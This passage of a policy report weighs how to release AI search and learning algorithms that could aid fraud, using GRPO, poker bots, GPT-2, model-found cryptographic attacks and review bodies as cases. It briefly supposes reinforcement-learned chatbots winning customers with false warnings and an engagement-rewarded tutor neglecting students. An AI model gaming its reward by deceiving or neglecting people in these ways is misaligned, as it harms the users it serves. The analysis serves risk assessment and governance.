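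Much of the recent gain in capability came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A better reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore add a lot of capability to a model that someone else has pretrained.

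The pace also may not be steady. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's pretrained models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital adds that measures of capability did not speed up to the same extent. The faster fall may reflect more computation as well as better algorithms, so it does not provide a new yearly rate. It is still a good reason to be wary of applying an average from 2025 to a decision in 2027.

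### What halving the computation is worth in months

Suppose that a new algorithm lets developers train a model with half the computation and no loss of quality. If the computation needed for a given capability already falls by a factor of g each year, an algorithm that cuts it by a factor of m brings the capability forward by

12 × log m / log g months

With m = 2 and g = 6, this is 12 × 0.693/1.792, or about 4.6 months. A fraud ring with a fixed computing budget that could otherwise have trained a suitable model in December could do so in mid-July. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that Muon, a published procedure for updating a model's parameters during training, provides a gain of this size, about a factor of two.

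The result depends on the yearly rate, and a faster trend makes a single paper worth less time.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Months gained by halving it |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 |
| 6 times | 4.6 |
| 9 times | 3.8 |
| 16 times | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 2.0 |

The calculation also assumes a fixed budget of computation. If the budget is a fixed amount of money, falling hardware prices help as well. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computation per dollar about every two years, which raises the yearly factor from 6 to about 8.5 and lowers the gain to 3.9 months. The leading companies also increase their spending. On Ho and colleagues' scale, halving the computation needed adds 0.168 × log 2, or 0.116 units of capability, while the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year from all causes. Those companies therefore gain about two and a half months from the same algorithm.

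A gain of a factor of two in the researchers' experiments may not hold at other sizes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which replacing an older type of neural network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved a factor of 6 in small training runs and 28 in runs a hundred times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one innovation saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a very large one. By the formula above, the small developer gains less than three weeks and the large one more than nine months. A gain that grows with scale therefore spreads capability less than one would expect from its headline figure, at least among people who train their own models from scratch.

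Many algorithms speed up only part of the work. If reinforcement learning takes 20% of the total computation and a new method halves that part, the total falls by 10% and the gain is about three weeks. But most small operators download a pretrained model and run only the part that the method speeds up, so they may gain the full 4.6 months.

Competing research can reduce the figure further. If another team would publish the same method two months later, the first paper can bring the capability forward by two months at most. It does not bring it forward at all for anyone who still could not have afforded the training by then, even with the new method. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this calculation out, so an assessor should report the result with and without it.

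The formula also assumes that progress is smooth and that the new paper adds to it. But the sixfold yearly gain, equivalent to about 2.6 halvings a year, already comes from papers like this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* emphasises a few large steps, such as the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against training data. If the new method is the next large step and nobody else is close to it, withholding it could delay others by much longer than 4.6 months.

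For search during use, the relevant cost is the cost of running the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the algorithmic part of the fall in this cost by dividing the total fall for open models by the fall in hardware prices. The same formula applies with that rate in place of the sixfold one. If better algorithms cut running costs threefold a year, a search method that needs half as many simulations is equivalent to 7.6 months of algorithmic progress. However, Ho and colleagues' benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and nobody has measured a comparable trend for persuasion or fraud.

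A delay of a few months matters if defenders will use the time to prepare. A platform that needs six weeks to retrain its fraud filter could finish well within 4.6 months, so the delay might prevent most of the harm. Teaching bank customers to distrust a convincing caller takes years, so a short delay would do little for them except postpone the losses. If a capability would let fraudsters take an extra $1 million a month, making it available 4.6 months earlier costs the victims about $4.6 million. An assessor can compare that sum with what the algorithm's honest users would gain in the same period.

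### How GRPO spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows how a general algorithm travels. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, in February 2024. The standard method at the time trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The program draws several answers to the same question, scores them, and compares each score r with the group's average:

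advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the telephone company's chatbot drafts four replies and the simulated customer stays after only one. That reply scores 1 and the others score 0, which gives them advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 respectively. The advantages are the same whether the successful reply offered a cheaper tariff or gave a false warning.

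*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raised a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Few people outside the field noticed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which showed that reinforcement learning could produce much stronger reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish the method. On January 20, 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with GRPO and comparable to o1 in ability. DeepSeek also published a paper on the training and let anyone download the model's parameters. An experimental version, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning alone.

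Replications followed within days. The TinyZero project at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect with a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30. By the end of January, the AI company Hugging Face had added GRPO to its training library and started an open project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

Knowing the algorithm was not enough to reproduce the full result. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that their first attempt with GRPO scored 30% on the same competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's version of the same base model. They reached 50% only after changing several details of the training. A fraud ring that had read only the description of GRPO would have had the same shortfall until the researchers published their changes and code with *DAPO*.

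GRPO may not have been necessary. TinyZero's developers got similar results with two other reinforcement learning methods, including the standard one that GRPO was meant to replace. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as *DeepSeekMath*, described a method that, like GRPO, needs no second model. If DeepSeek had kept GRPO secret, other developers would have had a close substitute within weeks. The algorithm's marginal risk was therefore small by Kapoor and colleagues' standard, although the line of research it belonged to changed what small developers could do.

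R1's strength also came from its base model. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's later training at $294,000, after a pretraining run that cost more than $5 million. Halving the cost of the later stage would save someone paying for both only about 2.5%, which brings the capability forward by about five days on a sixfold trend. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that training a Qwen model with GRPO and random rewards raised its mathematics score by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so much of the improvement seems to have come from ability that the Qwen model already had.

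GRPO has since been used in interactive systems. In June 2025 the video company Kuaishou described OneRec, a recommender trained with a modified version of GRPO to favour videos that a reward model scored highly. Time spent in Kuaishou's two main apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. But OneRec also replaced several older ranking programs with a single model, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from GRPO.

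## Choosing what to release

DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1 and let anyone download the model, but it did not release its training data or code. The developers of a search or learning algorithm can likewise release some parts of their work and withhold others. They can also decide when to release each part and who gets it first.

### From a result to a ready tool

Suppose a team has found a tree search that plans a chatbot's messages 20 times faster than existing methods. It could release the work in any of these forms, listed from least to most usable.

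| Form | What the recipient still has to do | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| The result alone | Find the method | Strong research groups, who learn that the method exists; defenders who need a warning |
| The method, as a paper or pseudocode | Write and debug the program | Competent developers; reviewers who want to check the claim |
| Code | Supply a policy, a way to predict responses and a score | Developers with little time or skill; researchers repeating the experiments |
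| Trained weights (a model's parameters) | Connect the model to a chatbot | Operators who cannot afford the data or the training |
| A ready tool | Choose whom to contact | Anyone, including a fraudster who cannot program |

Before choosing a form of release, the team should work out which part of the work a likely misuser lacks and would find hardest to replace, which may not be the most finished part. Any programmer can write best-of-n sampling in a few lines, so releasing code for it gives a misuser almost nothing new. But a fraud ring that could download a reward model like Hackenburg and colleagues' would not have to collect thousands of conversations to train its own.

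Whole AI systems can also be released at intermediate levels, which Irene Solaiman describes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). One level is hosted access, where people use a model on the developer's computers and cannot copy it. The developer can watch for misuse and end a user's access, which is impossible once that user has downloaded the weights.

A team can delay any of these forms of release, and it can also give defenders the work first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, by giving early access to JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Microsoft and a few dozen other companies. Protos' *Secret Claude model ‘better than all but the most skilled humans’* criticizes the absence of cryptocurrency companies, which are obvious targets for hackers. Choosing the vetted users also means choosing who gets protection first. In September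 2026, Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Vetted access is much less secure if users receive something they can copy. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking the code in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. With ten organisations, it is about 10%.

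Finally, the team can publish the method together with a defence. For the fast planner, the defence could be a large set of the messages it writes, which banks and telephone companies could use to train their filters.

### Pluribus and ReBeL

The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It first worked out a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, then improved on that strategy during each game by searching ahead from the current position. The search assumed that each opponent could switch between four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so it looked for moves that would work well against all four.

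The poker program Pluribus needed little computation. Its developers' university, Carnegie Mellon, reported that the rough strategy took 12,400 core hours to compute, compared with about 15 million for an earlier program, Libratus. During play, Pluribus ran on 28 processor cores. Anyone with the code could therefore have run it on rented computers and used it to win money from strangers.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm say they withheld the code because people play poker commercially, so the risk of releasing it outweighs the benefit. They published pseudocode instead. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the pseudocode was meant to let other AI researchers generally reproduce the work, while the code would probably have helped superhuman poker programs spread. Brown told Business Insider that the concern was the effect on the poker community.

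Sandholm also had a commercial interest in withholding the code. He had founded two companies with exclusive licences to technology from his laboratory, and Pluribus incorporated large parts of that technology. Releasing the code would have given away something the companies had paid to control. The safety reason is plausible and would have been enough by itself, but we cannot tell from this case what a team with nothing to sell would have done.

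ReBeL, a more general program from Facebook, followed in 2020. Like AlphaZero, it improved by alternating search and learning, but it could also handle hidden cards because it worked with the probabilities of the cards each player might hold. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, ReBeL's developers, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, named cheating at games such as poker as the most immediate misuse risk. Earlier programs generally assumed certain bet sizes and numbers of chips, and adapting them to others took too long to do during a hand. ReBeL could work out a strategy for any bet sizes and numbers of chips in seconds.

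The researchers wrote that they withheld the poker code "partly for this reason", but did not give their other reasons. They instead released the code for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that people play less competitively. This let other researchers run the algorithm and check that it worked, but anyone who wanted to cheat at poker would have had to write the poker version themselves. That was a bigger obstacle in 2020 than it is now, because software agents can do much of the programming.

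Players were cheating at online poker before either program appeared, and they still were afterwards. They could already buy solvers, which calculate near-optimal strategies, and some consulted them during games. In September 2020 the poker site GGPoker announced that it had banned 13 accounts for using such help and confiscated about $1.2 million. In 2024 *Bloomberg Businessweek* described a Russian business that had been running poker bots since long before Pluribus. By 2023 the training site GTO Wizard was selling, for study, a neural-network solver that could handle unusual bet sizes in seconds, the ability that had worried ReBeL's developers.

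Withholding the code did not keep the capability out of reach for long. It may still have spared poker sites a sudden influx of free superhuman bots, but nobody can measure that effect because there is no comparable industry where the developers released everything. Withholding the code hindered research fairly little, since other teams had the pseudocode and the Liar's Dice program.

### GPT-2's staged release

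OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages. In February 2019 it described the model but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It was concerned that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It also wanted to give researchers and governments time to discuss how to release such models. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

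In August, without waiting for OpenAI, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that withholding a model offers little protection if people without special expertise can reproduce it, and that researchers need large models to learn how to detect their output. Other critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and attracted publicity by doing so.

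OpenAI concluded that releasing the model in stages had been worthwhile. In surveys by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Both sides could cite that last finding, since it was consistent with the caution having worked and with little caution having been needed.

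The stages gave OpenAI evidence it could use before the next step. But an algorithm is harder to release in stages than a model, because anyone with a tree search that runs 10 simulations can usually set it to run 1,000. Developers could instead release the applications in stages, as ReBeL's developers did, or withhold the trained parts.

### Attacks on cryptography in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to make several such decisions in 2026, when their models found new mathematical attacks on cryptography. Although these attacks do not involve persuading anyone, the cases are useful comparisons for an assessor because the companies had general methods to publish and, in most cases, someone to warn before publishing.

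The first concerned HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its stated sender. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, asked academics whether the attack was correct, and shared advance copies with the US government and companies. In July it published the full attack with working demonstration code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code can also create new keys for the smallest version and test the attack on them. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

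Full release made sense here because nobody was using HAWK yet and NIST, the US standards agency, publishes candidates so that people can look for flaws in them. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Even Leiden University, an institution behind the broken scheme, publicised the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic consulted government and industry partners about the risk but has not published what they thought.

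The second decision was harder because it affected standards that people have begun to adopt. On November 16, Anthropic shared results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, with members of an outside panel. The results included a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Two weeks later, the panel published its view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack is no threat in practice, because breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It also expected somebody to improve the attack soon and recommended that the standards bodies prepare more alternatives.

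The panel's method is worth copying, though two weeks is a short time for difficult mathematics and the panel called its assessment "initial". The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating its cost, so it assessed something closer to what a capable attacker would have than to what Anthropic had provided. Someone assessing a conversational planner could likewise let a current agent tune it for a week first.

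Anthropic's July post asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that people already rely on. The question had become a practical one by December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The statement left out the methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates might have helped others estimate how hard the weaknesses are to find.

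Publishing even the bare result lets other laboratories know there is a weakness to look for. The companies accepted this risk because the defence already exists and mostly needs people to install it. They are moving their own systems to the newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, and an announcement gives everybody else a reason to hurry.

An unpublished method can still be stolen. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, without naming sources, that the US government asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency disputes that it asked for a pause. The companies answer the general argument for a pause by quoting the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making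 the same discoveries.

Nobody can withdraw or replace a customer's trust in her bank the way HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme. If a research team developed a better planner of fraudulent messages, the closest equivalent to those designers would be banks and platforms. The team could notify them, but banks and platforms would need time to prepare filters and warnings.

### The fast 3-SAT algorithms

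In October both companies published a more general algorithm, which solves a problem called 3-SAT. The problem consists of a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches and holds if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule or show that none exists. Many problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can be translated into 3-SAT. For almost 30 years computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's model refuted this assumption, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day after OpenAI's announcement.

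OpenAI treated the AI-written proofs as raw data that people still had to understand. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the company asked outside experts to organise that work and followed their advice on how to release each result. For 3-SAT, it approached Ryan Williams of MIT, who recruited the two computer scientists behind the original assumption. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a secrecy agreement. They found the first version completely unreadable, so they prepared a clearer one before the release. Anthropic's paper has an open licence and is labelled as mostly AI-generated text, of which people understand "some parts".

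These were reviews of correctness and clarity. No misuse review of either algorithm is on record.

This omission did little harm, because OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, when the algorithm becomes faster than trying every setting. Even the faster version, in the appendix of OpenAI's paper, tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses (switches or rules), and no computer could store a problem that large. The algorithm therefore fails the earlier test for a direct path, because it would not ease any limit that an operator faces now. OpenAI's paper could have settled the question in a sentence by stating this number, which Szeider worked out from the paper's own parameters.

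However, the ideas in a proof can be useful even when the algorithm is not. By the end of November, other researchers had used OpenAI's result to devise slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems, as CIRG mentions in a footnote. Unlike Anthropic's, those attacks run on ordinary computers. There is no sign that they endanger anyone, but a result in pure theory affected research on security systems within five weeks. That is a reason to ask a specialist for a brief opinion before publication, such as a cryptographer for a theoretical result like this one or a fraud specialist for a planning algorithm.

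### What laboratories keep secret

Laboratories publish much less about how they train their models than about what their models discover. OpenAI, for example, has been secretive about how it trained o1.

The best-documented recent case is a safety assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

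Anthropic has both a safety reason and a business reason to redact information that speeds up other developers. Releasing it could shorten the time available to make AI safe, and the company could also lose customers. Both motives would lead it to redact the same pages, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which one mattered more.

METR's agreement with Anthropic limited the damage from redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing and that an independent party has seen it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions in exchange for this access, though he would have liked fewer, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full report.

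An earlier omission is harder to justify. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither safety nor commerce seems to require leaving out Anthropic's uncertainty about its estimate, since a rival could not use it to train a better model.

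Assessors will often meet mixed motives like these, and they don't need to work out which ones are sincere. They can ask developers who would misuse the withheld part and what would have to happen before the developers would release it. The December statement on cryptography does fairly well on both questions, because the danger comes from people who would break encryption and it shrinks as systems move to the new standards. A trade secret has no such end point, since it stays valuable for as long as competitors lack it. Developers should also disclose any licence or product that depends on the withheld part, as Carnegie Mellon did for Pluribus. Commercial secrecy is legitimate, but a misuse assessment should not count it as a safety measure.

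### What openness and restriction each protect

Some of the best evidence for openness comes from mistakes and limits that outsiders found. Szeider could not have calculated where the 3-SAT algorithm becomes useful if OpenAI had not published its details. Checking a result can also take much longer than discovering it. Mythos Preview found an improved attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If a company keeps a result to itself, its own staff have to do all the checking, and they may lack the expertise.

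Openness also affects who has power. If only a few companies know how to train a persuasive model with little data, they can use the method on billions of people, and outsiders will struggle even to describe what is happening. If the method is published, a consumer organisation can build the same planner and test which customers it frightens. The telephone company's customers have more to gain from publication than from secrecy, because the company already has the search algorithm it is misusing.

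The strongest argument for restriction is that a team that waits can still publish later, but publication cannot be undone. This applies most to finished tools and weights, which remove nearly all the work of misuse. Releasing these forms also has smaller benefits, since reviewers can check a planner from its pseudocode and a harmless demonstration, and very few of them need a working chatbot that can impersonate a bank.

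Restricting release fails when misusers already have what they need or could easily rebuild it, as with GPT-2. It also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Defenders outside the vetted group remain unprotected, honest developers repeat others' work, and the public has to trust the people who hold the secret.

For most search and learning algorithms, researchers should publish the method and hold back the parts that adapt it to a harmful use. Liu and Beam, for example, could release the paper on their tree search with the code for tic-tac-toe and the simulated household, which is enough for anyone to check the gain, and leave out any simulator of customers. Delaying release makes sense only if the developers can name the defence that needs the time, who is preparing it and when they will review the decision.

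### Matching the form of release to the risk

The table lists restrictions from mildest to strictest. If several rows fit, the lowest one applies. If a developer and an independent reviewer disagree about which row fits, the team should wait until it has tested the disputed point, since most such disagreements concern something measurable, such as how long an agent needs to rebuild the missing code.

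| What the assessment found | Release | Hold back or add |
|---|---|---|
| No direct path to harm, or no gain at any practical scale (the 3-SAT algorithms) | Result, method and code | Add a sentence on the scale at which the method would start to matter |
| A direct path, but likely misusers already have a close substitute (GRPO) | Result, method and code | Name the substitute, and report side effects at high search budgets |
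| The risk lies mainly in one application (ReBeL) | Method, and code for a harmless application | Hold back code and settings for the risky application |
| Someone can remove the weakness before it does harm (HAWK) | Everything, on an agreed date | Warn that person or organisation first |
| Misuse depends on a part that is scarce, such as a reward model trained on thousands of real conversations | Method and general code | Hold back weights and data; offer vetted researchers hosted access |
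| Large uplift, and defenders need a known period to prepare (the December weaknesses) | Result, with instructions for defenders | Hold back the method until the defence is in place, and set a date for review |
| Large uplift, and no workable defence yet | A general warning; details only to independent reviewers and people working on a defence | Hold back method, code, weights and tools; review the decision at fixed intervals |

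## Review by institutions and the law

Researchers and companies mostly decide what to release, but other institutions can ask for an assessment first. A funder can ask when a team applies for money, a university committee before the project begins, and a conference when the paper is finished. Export authorities become involved when technology crosses a border, and market regulators when a product reaches users. Later reviewers can find out more about how a system is used, but they can change less about its algorithm.

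### Stanford's review before funding

Institutional review boards at US universities protect the people who take part in research. Under federal guidance, they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. If a team tested a persuasive planner on volunteers, the board would check consent and debriefing. It would have no control over how a fraudster later used the planner, and it would probably never review a project with only simulated users.

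Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Applicants to an AI grant programme wrote a short statement of the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. After the usual scientific review, at least two faculty members read each proposal that the programme wanted to fund, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The panel then discussed the most worrying proposals and decided which teams had to reply. The programme kept the final decision but released the money only when this process was complete.

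Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Stanford therefore began asking them for a general principle for dealing with each risk and a design decision that applied it. A team working on a chatbot planner could not meet this requirement by writing that misuse is possible but unlikely.

One of the larger proposals was for AI tutors that would use reinforcement learning. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for long-term engagement might concentrate on the students it could most easily keep and neglect those likely to drop out. This is the same proxy problem as the honest telephone company's, and the panel raised it before anyone had built the system. The researchers said that preventing it was one of their research goals and promised to work with specialists in educational equity.

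The panel had less success addressing deliberate misuse. A team developing models to interpret satellite images argued that authoritarian governments could already build such models, so the project added little risk. Panelists objected that this assumed other data would be more attractive to those governments, and that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it. They suggested gathering evidence on existing surveillance of people in each area, but did not require the team to reply.

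Of the 41 proposals in the first year, the panel asked for a response from all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every proposal. Researchers raised dual use in ten of the statements for small proposals, and panelists raised it as a new issue in eight. In a survey answered by 23 of the 35 small teams, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design. When interviewers asked for details, four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made. Some researchers had applied partly because of the review, and the study had no comparison group, so the results show the process is workable but don't measure how much harm it prevents.

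In advice to a federal funder, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which awards the grants, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals in five years and that 61% of the institute's projects carried a risk of deliberate misuse (Stanford HAI, 2024). Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required a one-page statement, even for grants of at most $75,000. When most projects raise a concern, its presence alone does not help reviewers choose which projects need more attention. Reviewers need to know what each project adds and which safeguards are practical.

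One team proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. An example in the statement template made the researchers realise that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework for addressing misuse in biomedicine.

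Stanford HAI also found it more productive to examine a technology in a particular setting than by itself. This approach suits a tutor or a medical tool, but a general search algorithm is not built for one setting. A funder could ask the team to choose the most plausible interactive use and address only that one, which would keep the statement from becoming a long list of everything planning can do.

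Most funders give applicants little reason to disclose possible harms. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), large public funders ask about impact in terms of public benefit and the needs of society, so an applicant gains nothing by volunteering a possible harm. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation asked how to build ethical and security considerations into its reviews. Stanford HAI recommended extending the existing statement on benefits to cover harms and adding one or two reviewers to judge them. This would take less work than setting up a separate panel and would cover many more algorithms than a single university could.

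### Germany's advisory committees

Germany relies on committees at research institutions rather than grant conditions. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports at least 122 committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. Under the model rules for these committees, researchers should seek advice before starting a project that poses significant risks to human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. This applies mainly to work likely to produce knowledge or technology that others could misuse directly.

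The list of harms covers fraud because it includes property, but the word "directly" is more restrictive. A drug-discovery program that can also predict poisons easily qualifies, and some members of the national committee that supports the local committees have used that case for a practice consultation. A tree search needs a language model, a score and a supply of targets before it can be used to defraud anyone. Almost no algorithm would qualify if committees read "directly" to mean "without any additions", but a planner that needs only ordinary engineering would qualify if they read it to mean "without further research", as in the earlier test for a direct path.

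The committees considered at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, about one per committee, and nine ended in a clearly negative opinion. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert see this as evidence that truly worrying research is rare. They may be right, but researchers who do not recognise a risk will not ask for advice about it. The report also notes that many committees lack established procedures and can lose their expertise between cases. A committee with so few cases will need outside help to assess a paper on reinforcement learning.

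The committees advise, and the researcher remains responsible for the decision. This respects academic freedom and probably makes people more willing to ask for advice. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that advice is not enough when the danger is military use. They want institutions to be able to veto the transfer and deployment of research that crosses thresholds set in advance, with the veto open to appeal. In their model, each person added to a chain of decisions makes responsibility harder to enforce, and with six people only about 13% is enforceable. With a veto the figure rises to 100%, but only because they built that value into the model, so the example illustrates their argument without providing evidence for it.

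Their proposed veto would not cover publication either. It could stop a university from licensing a persuasive chatbot to a particular buyer, but the buyer could still read the paper and build one. Germany's advisory committees can at least discuss the paper before publication.

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues for assessing risks early in a project because AI is so difficult to govern later. He recommends checklists, pre-registration (recording a study's plans before carrying it out) and ethics committees like those in medicine, with procedures suited to AI. Pre-registration could be particularly useful for a search algorithm. Before the main experiments, a team could record which interactive tasks it will test and how large an effect would make it withhold the code, so it could not change the threshold after seeing the results. However, algorithm research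 often changes direction, so a plan written with the grant application might describe a method the team later abandons.

### Why biology can use a list

The life sciences have more definite criteria for when research needs review. Under the US policy of May 2024 on dual-use research, a project falls into the first category if it involves a listed pathogen or toxin, it can reasonably be expected to produce one of nine listed outcomes, and others could misuse its results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape detection. A second category covers work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

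The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after the president ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. That deadline passed without a replacement. Since then, laboratories have had to check their funders' latest notices before relying on the 2024 list.

A list of viruses that require review saves time even if the list changes, because a laboratory knows which viruses it holds. Learning algorithms have no equivalent. If a regulator listed "tree search", the rule would cover chess programs and theorem provers but miss a planner that did the same job by another method. If it listed the training algorithm GRPO, developers could switch to a close substitute. If it listed effects, such as "makes a chatbot more persuasive", someone would have to assess an algorithm to find out whether it needed assessment.

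The list of outcomes is the better part to copy. A funder could require review when a project trains a reward model on changes in people's beliefs or spending, searches over messages to people, or plans how a feed will change its users' interests. Researchers know in advance whether they intend to do these things. This requirement would not cover a general method such as Liu and Beam's tree search, which would still need the test for a direct path.

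### Export control and published research

US export rules control who receives a technology, but they exclude most academic research. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, for example from a public website. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. A paper on tree search with freely available code is therefore outside the regulations, even if a foreign fraud ring downloads it.

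These exclusions can work against cautious release. Suppose a team publishes its method but sends the code for a persuasive chatbot only to vetted researchers. Because the code is neither published nor intended for publication, the regulations can apply to it, even when a foreign colleague receives it inside the United States. The team may not need a licence, because the rules for ordinary software depend mainly on the destination, the recipient and the use. But it has to check, unlike a team that posted everything online.

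The exclusions are reasonable because licensing cannot keep a paper from one country once everyone can read it, and science would suffer if researchers needed permission to speak at a conference. A broader rule would also face a constitutional obstacle, since a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to send an AI model's weights to many countries if the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best published ones. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it.

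Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about better algorithms. It applied to trained models rather than the methods used to train them, and a more efficient method could have produced an equally capable model below the limit. The rule also would not have stopped a fraudster from adding a planner to any model he could download.

### China and TikTok's algorithm

China has controlled an algorithm for an interactive system more directly. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation based on data analysis to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to transfer the technology behind TikTok's feed.

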